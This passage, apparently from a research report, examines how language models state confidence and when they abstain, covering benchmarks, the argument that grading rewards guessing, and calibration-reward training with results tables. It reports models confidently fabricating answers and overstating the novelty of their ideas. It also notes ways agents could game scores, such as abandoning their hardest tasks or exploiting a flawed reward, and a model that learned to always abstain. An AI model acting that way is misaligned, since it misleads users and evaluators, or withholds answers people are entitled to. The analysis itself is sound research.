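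On AA-Omniscience, which mostly tests recall, extra reasoning seems to have little effect on what the best models know. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly at its second-highest effort setting and 68% at its highest. In 2025, GPT-5 at high effort still gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark of abstention by Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. This doesn't contradict the GPT-5 result. The GPT-5 comparison changes how long one trained model thinks, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models that had been through different training. A model may use extra thinking time to catch errors and still have learned in training to finish with an answer however weak its evidence is. A developer who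 wants to know whether reasoning helps therefore has to test both changes, and should expect the answer to vary between models.

In ConfidenceBench too, the larger model in each generation had the lower Brier score. For example, Claude Opus beat Claude Sonnet at every release. Since larger models are also more accurate, this comparison can't show that they are better at judging their own answers.

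### What developers report

Developers publish findings on their own models that outside testers can't always repeat, though these are rarely strict calibration measurements. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card, the safety report released with the model. The card covers exercises in which people used the model on research problems, some involving viruses that infect bacteria and others involving rare-earth elements.

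Most participants, 27 of 32, said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were when they were minor variations on existing work, and called it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This is a judgement about the model's research, since the quoted passages include no comparison of stated probabilities with outcomes. Anthropic could measure this calibration by asking the model how likely experts are to call an idea new, and then asking the experts. An agent with this bias will choose minor variations too often when it picks its most promising idea.

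Google says Gemini 4 Neon had its lowest fabrication rate so far in internal tests with Antigravity, its tool for AI coding agents. Google gives no figure, so the result can't be compared with Carbon's or Argon's scores, and a model has different opportunities to fabricate in a coding session than when answering a factual question.

### Questions whose answers already exist

All the tests with numbers above use separate questions whose answers the evaluators already had. That makes them easy to grade but leaves out most of what an agent has to judge. An agent needs the probability that a whole plan will work. Calibrated confidence in single answers doesn't provide that probability, because errors can compound from step to step and search favours plans that the agent overrates.

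Some longer tests of agents score abstaining as failure. Artificial Analysis runs one called Harvey LAB-AA, in which agents prepare legal documents from case files. The instructions allow an agent to abandon a task only if it is genuinely impossible, and not "to escape difficulty". An abandoned task scores zero, as does a finished one that contains a serious invented claim, so an agent never improves its headline score by abandoning a task it has even a small chance of completing. The average number of hallucinations per task also excludes abandoned tasks, so an agent that gives up on its hardest cases could appear to invent less.

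An evaluator could test calibration on plans directly by having the agent state its probability of success before it starts, then using a Brier score to compare that forecast with the outcome. If an agent claims 90% and succeeds 80% of the time, the evaluator would need about 64 plans at that confidence level before the 10-point gap is twice the sampling error. Artificial Analysis measured an average cost of $26.54 per task for Fable 5.2 on its Intelligence Index, so 64 plans of that size would cost about $1,700. A developer could afford that, but the wait for outcomes is harder to avoid. A plan to cut a company's energy bill may take a year to evaluate, and by then the model that made the forecast is likely to have been replaced.

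## Why do models guess, and what training makes them abstain when they should?

An agent can't improve its headline score on Harvey LAB-AA by abandoning a task, and the same is true of most other tests of language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of grading keeps models guessing. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is only 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by writing it down, so leaving a blank never raises the expected score.

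Grading explains why guessing survives later training. It doesn't explain why a model makes false statements in the first place.

### How true text can produce false statements

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make false statements after this stage even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible false statements. The classifier's test consists half of true statements from the text and half of random false ones. Then

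$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of the model's statements that are false, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $V$ is the set of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures the difference between the share of the model's output that is above the cut-off and the share of the text that is. Ordinary training pushes a model towards a small $\delta$.

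The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts a false statement, that statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice its share of the test. When the classifier rejects a true statement, the model writes that statement too rarely. Since the model's output has to match the text overall, most of the probability missing from these true statements goes to false ones.

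Birthdays are a good example because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern tells them apart. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates the share that the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about capital cities, which appear many times. Adding "I don't know" statements to the text doesn't remove this lower bound on errors, because the proof already allows for them.

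### Grading that rewards guesses

Later training can teach a model to decline, but developers compare the resulting models mostly by accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
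| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

The o4-mini model is more accurate, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers as the other model. The other model scores higher if a wrong answer loses more than about 4% of the points a right one earns.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) adds that a benchmark has a more direct effect when developers also train on it. It cites an experiment in which training on school mathematics problems, with no tools involved, made models more likely to call tools that weren't available. The rewards had favoured always producing an answer, and the models carried that habit over to tool use.

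Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tested the incentive directly in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* by training three open models with two different rewards. One gave 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and the other also penalised errors. On a score that penalised errors, the models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This supports the claim that accuracy rewards in training produce guessing, but the experiment doesn't measure how much public leaderboards influence developers.

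### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to the questions in existing tests, for example that a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. They tried this on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice, compares the two answers and abstains if they disagree. Each cell shows the average score without and with the safeguard:

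| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On an ordinary accuracy test, the safeguard makes every model look worse, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. When the rule is stated, the safeguard helps everywhere. The comparison in the middle column is slightly unfair, though, because there the safeguard never abstains and instead picks the better of the two answers.

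If scoring penalised errors, it would favour the safeguard even when the question didn't mention the penalty. In that case, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty in the question helps the model without the safeguard, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

### Objections, and the risk of too much abstention

The SimpleQA example also weakens the argument somewhat. OpenAI built a model that declined half the questions while accuracy leaderboards dominated, so developers can resist the pressure to guess. Ravikumar accepts that training for honesty has already reduced the problem and calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore learn to abstain when test instructions include a penalty for wrong answers and still guess in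 everyday use.

A stronger worry is that rewarding "I don't know" produces models that decline too much. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about obscure facts, asking for a best guess after each abstention to see how many right answers the model had withheld. When the prompt didn't mention abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. When the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, 22% of its answers were wrong, but it answered 29% of the questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered 0.2% of questions after the same instruction.

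Zong and colleagues did better with a prompt that asks for a confidence, gives some principles about honest assertion and sets payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. With these payoffs, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when confidence is above 70%. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of the questions and kept 81% of its right answers, with an error rate of 36%. Ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the same number gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%. Averaged over three models, however, the prompt did better than the ranking.

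### Whether models act on their confidence

A stated penalty can only work if a model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this on GPT-4o, by now an old model, and three open models. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and ran four phases:

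1. Each model answered without an option to abstain. The researchers took the probability it gave to its chosen option and rescaled it, using 1,000 other questions, so that it roughly matched accuracy.
2. The models got the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers changed the confidence inside one model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the difference between its average internal activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted this difference while it answered.
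4. They told the models to abstain below a given confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions in the second phase, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. Its abstention rate fell gradually as confidence rose, from roughly 73% at 57% confidence to 50% at about 77% and 27% at 97%. In the third phase, Gemma abstained 67% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that low confidence causes abstention in that model.

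A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain and still abstain poorly. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined more than half, and its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%. Per 100 questions, it avoided about 23 wrong answers and lost about 34 right ones, so abstaining helped only if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.5 times the reward for a right one. The prompt had also falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, which probably encouraged the model to decline.

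GPT-4o adjusted in the right direction when given different confidence thresholds, but it didn't follow them accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of 46%, although it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the prompt told it to abstain only below 10% confidence.

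Moon's own study tested whether smaller open models follow a stated scoring rule. It used 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 short factual questions. The prompt stated the rule of Kalai and colleagues with thresholds from 50% to 99%. In some runs, the prompt also instructed the model to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this instruction raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, the opposite of what the rule requires.

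Moon then told each model the probability that its answer was right, so that it did not have to estimate this itself, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

The two studies are compatible. Kumaran and colleagues showed that models are more likely to abstain when their confidence is low, and Moon showed that small models barely change how often they abstain when the penalty for errors stated in the prompt changes. Both can be true of a model that compares its confidence with a built-in threshold and largely ignores that penalty.

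The remaining differences probably come from the models and the prompts. Kumaran and colleagues used larger models and told them to estimate a probability first and then compare it with the threshold. Gemma hardly abstained with this prompt, so they wrote 20 variations and kept the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. They also left out a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions. Like GPT-4o, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored worse than a model that never answers.

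### Training with a proper scoring reward

Developers can train a model to state a confidence that deserves to be compared with a threshold. The usual starting point is reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence makes no difference to it. Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a proper scoring rule:

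1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, each with its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $p$.
2. A verifier marks each answer right ($y = 1$) or wrong ($y = 0$).
3. Each attempt earns $R = y - (p - y)^2$, a point for being right minus the Brier penalty for its confidence.
4. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.51 at 30%. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%. Because the Brier score is proper, the expected reward is highest, at $q^2$, when the stated confidence $p$ equals the true chance of being right, $q$. The model can therefore earn more by solving more questions or by stating its confidence more accurately. Without the point for being right, it could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrong with 0% confidence.

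Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, writing the reward as $2p - p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. They applied it to questions that require several facts. Wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence made up 89% of the model's errors before training and 4% afterwards.

### Separating confidence before and after reasoning

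A model that reasons at length can state its confidence before it starts or after it has an answer. The first is an estimate of its chance of getting the question right, and the second is an estimate of the chance that this particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains both. Suppose the model gets a question right in six of eight attempts. The target for its confidence before reasoning is 75% in all eight attempts, because it has only the question to go on. The target after reasoning is 100% for the six right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones, because the model can now judge a particular solution. Each confidence earns a Brier reward against its own target.

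Training both from the start failed. The method rewards an attempt for doing better than the other attempts at the same question. If all eight attempts begin by stating 70% confidence, they earn the same reward for it, so the comparison doesn't push the model to change that number. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained the first confidence alone for 400 of the 500 steps with a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps with a 30-billion-parameter one.

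They also trained the same models with RLCR and with a reward for correctness alone. Calibration error is in percentage points:

| Method and model | Questions | Calibration error | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only, 7 billion | Maths | 20.8 → 21.1 | 76% → 79% |
| RLCR, 7 billion | Maths | 20.8 → 9.2 | 76% → 79% |
| CALIBER, 7 billion | Maths | 20.8 → 2.8 | 76% → 78% |
| Correctness only, 30 billion | Maths | 13.7 → 16.2 | 75% → 83% |
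| RLCR, 30 billion | Maths | 13.7 → 2.9 | 75% → 83% |
| CALIBER, 30 billion | Maths | 13.7 → 2.2 | 75% → 82% |
| Guo and colleagues | Facts | 38.3 → 4.9 | 35% → 36% |

Calibration improved with little or no loss of accuracy. The separate confidences helped the smaller model much more than the larger one, for which RLCR was already nearly as good. Finlay and colleagues chose which stage of each training run to report using the same maths questions they report results on, so the maths figures probably overstate the performance of all their methods somewhat.

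A method that trained only the confidence before reasoning reached 2.3 points with the larger model, but it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 51% of the time. That is close to the system that assigns 60% confidence to everything. CALIBER gave the right answer higher confidence 80% of the time.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Other methods reward the decision itself rather than a stated probability, with a positive reward for a right answer, a negative one for a wrong answer and something in between for abstaining. The relative sizes of these rewards set the confidence threshold that the model learns for answering. In a variant by Guo and colleagues, the model writes a marker during its reasoning whenever it is uncertain. A right answer scores 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scores −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards,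 the model should use the marker when its chance of being right is below 57%.

The share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38% to 59%, and accuracy rose from 18% to 29%. Most of the gain in accuracy may come from better formatting. Only 59% of responses ended with an answer in the required form before training, and nearly all did afterward. Among responses in the required form, accuracy was close to 30% both before and after training.

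Terven and colleagues compared abstention learned through rewards with a threshold applied outside the model. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model, and a score that gives $1 - t$ for a right answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where $t$ is a threshold stated in the prompt. They trained with thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested with 65% and 85%. The alternatives left the answering model alone:

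- **Calibrated threshold.** The original model rates whether its own answer is true, and a formula fitted on 500 questions turns the rating into a probability. The system shows the answer if this probability is above $t$.
- **Learned selector.** A separately trained copy of the model predicts whether an answer is right, after learning from 8,000 marked answers. The system calibrates this prediction and applies the same threshold.

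| Method | Score on TriviaQA | Answer rate | Wrong among answers | Score on NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold in the prompt, no training | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
| Best of four trained abstention policies | +0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated threshold | +0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 |
| Never answering | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

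The trained policies did much better than the untrained model, but their results varied between training runs, and none reliably beat the plain calibrated threshold. The policies also hardly responded to the threshold in the prompt. When that threshold rose from 65% to 85%, one policy's answer rate fell by 2 points, while the selector's fell from about 41% to 21%.

Terven and colleagues point to a possible reason. Suppose a model answers in all eight attempts at a question and gets three right. With $t$ = 65%, each right answer earns 0.35 and each wrong one loses 0.65. With $t$ = 85%, each right answer earns 0.15 and each wrong one loses 0.85. The gap is 1 point in both cases, and training only compares attempts with each other, so the model learns the same thing from either threshold. The threshold matters only when some attempts abstain. The opposite failure also occurs. Moon cites a study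 in which a model trained with an abstention reward ended up always abstaining.

Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model should have answered more questions at 30%, which was not in the training, than at 50%, but it answered fewer (17% versus 31%). Training on four thresholds corrected this. However, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions the model answered at a 75% threshold from 5% to 93%.

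### New subjects and longer plans

Finlay and colleagues tested CALIBER on subjects it hadn't trained on, without further adjustment. The last column gives the Brier score for always stating the model's average accuracy on those questions, which nobody would know in advance. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
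| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths (the training subject) | 78% | 20.8 → 2.8 | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 63% | 27.6 → 8.2 | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 38% | 41.9 → 9.3 | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 5% | 72.0 → 29.6 | 0.163 | 0.048 |

Calibration improved on every benchmark, but it was worse where accuracy was lower. On GPQA, the larger model's confidence was more useful than a constant (0.205 against 0.244), but the smaller model's was not. On SimpleQA, where the model most needs to abstain, it was still overconfident by about 30 points.

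The external thresholds had the same problem. On NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google, the learned selector still gave right answers a higher score than wrong ones 79% of the time. But its probabilities had been fitted on TriviaQA, and at a threshold of 65%, 46% of its answers were wrong when at most 35% should have been. When Moon fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, a set of obscure facts, answering at a threshold of 75% was worse than never answering. When they were fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still useful. The ranking of answers seems to carry over better than the probabilities, so a developer who moves to a new subject should refit the probabilities on marked answers from that subject. In one of Moon's tests, 100 marked questions were too few to beat never answering, but 200 were enough.

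None of these studies trained or tested a model on multi-step plans. Finlay and colleagues list tool use and longer interactions as future work. Their pre-reasoning confidence estimate is the closest to what a planner needs, since it estimates, before the system begins a task, how often the system succeeds at it. To train this estimate for plans, a developer would have to run each task several times where failures do no harm and use the success rate as the target.

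### One confidence, many costs

A fixed habit of abstaining suits one cost of error, and a calibrated confidence can serve many. Suppose a model gets 100 questions, and its confidence is 95% on 40 of them, 70% on 30 and 30% on the other 30, all correctly calibrated. A system with an adjustable threshold answers whenever the confidence is above $c/(1+c)$, where $c$ is the penalty for an error. The two fixed systems always answer the same groups:

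| Error penalty $c$ | Adjustable threshold | Always answers the 95% and 70% groups | Always answers only the 95% group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 68 | 59 | 38 |
| 1 | 48 | 48 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 26 | 32 |
| 9 | 20 | −40 | 20 |

Each fixed system matches the adjustable one at some penalties and does much worse at others.

The Brier reward trains for all of these costs together. Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of the scores at individual thresholds, and for the Brier score this is easy to check with the scoring that Terven and colleagues use. A system with 80% confidence in a wrong answer gives that answer at every threshold $t$ below 80% and loses $t$ each time, when abstaining would have lost nothing. If the answer is right, the system abstains at every threshold above 80% and misses a gain of $1 - t$. Averaged over all thresholds and doubled, the regret for a confidence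 $p$ is

$$2\int_0^p t\,dt = p^2 \ \text{ if wrong}, \qquad 2\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2 \ \text{ if right},$$

which is the Brier penalty. A reward with one fixed price for errors covers only one point in that range.

A model trained for a single penalty can still be the better choice when the penalty for a wrong answer is known and high. Moon cites work in which such models beat an external threshold at high penalties. A high threshold also leaves little room for calibration error. If the 40 answers with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time on a new subject, a system with a penalty of 9 still answers all of them and loses 40 points instead of gaining 20.
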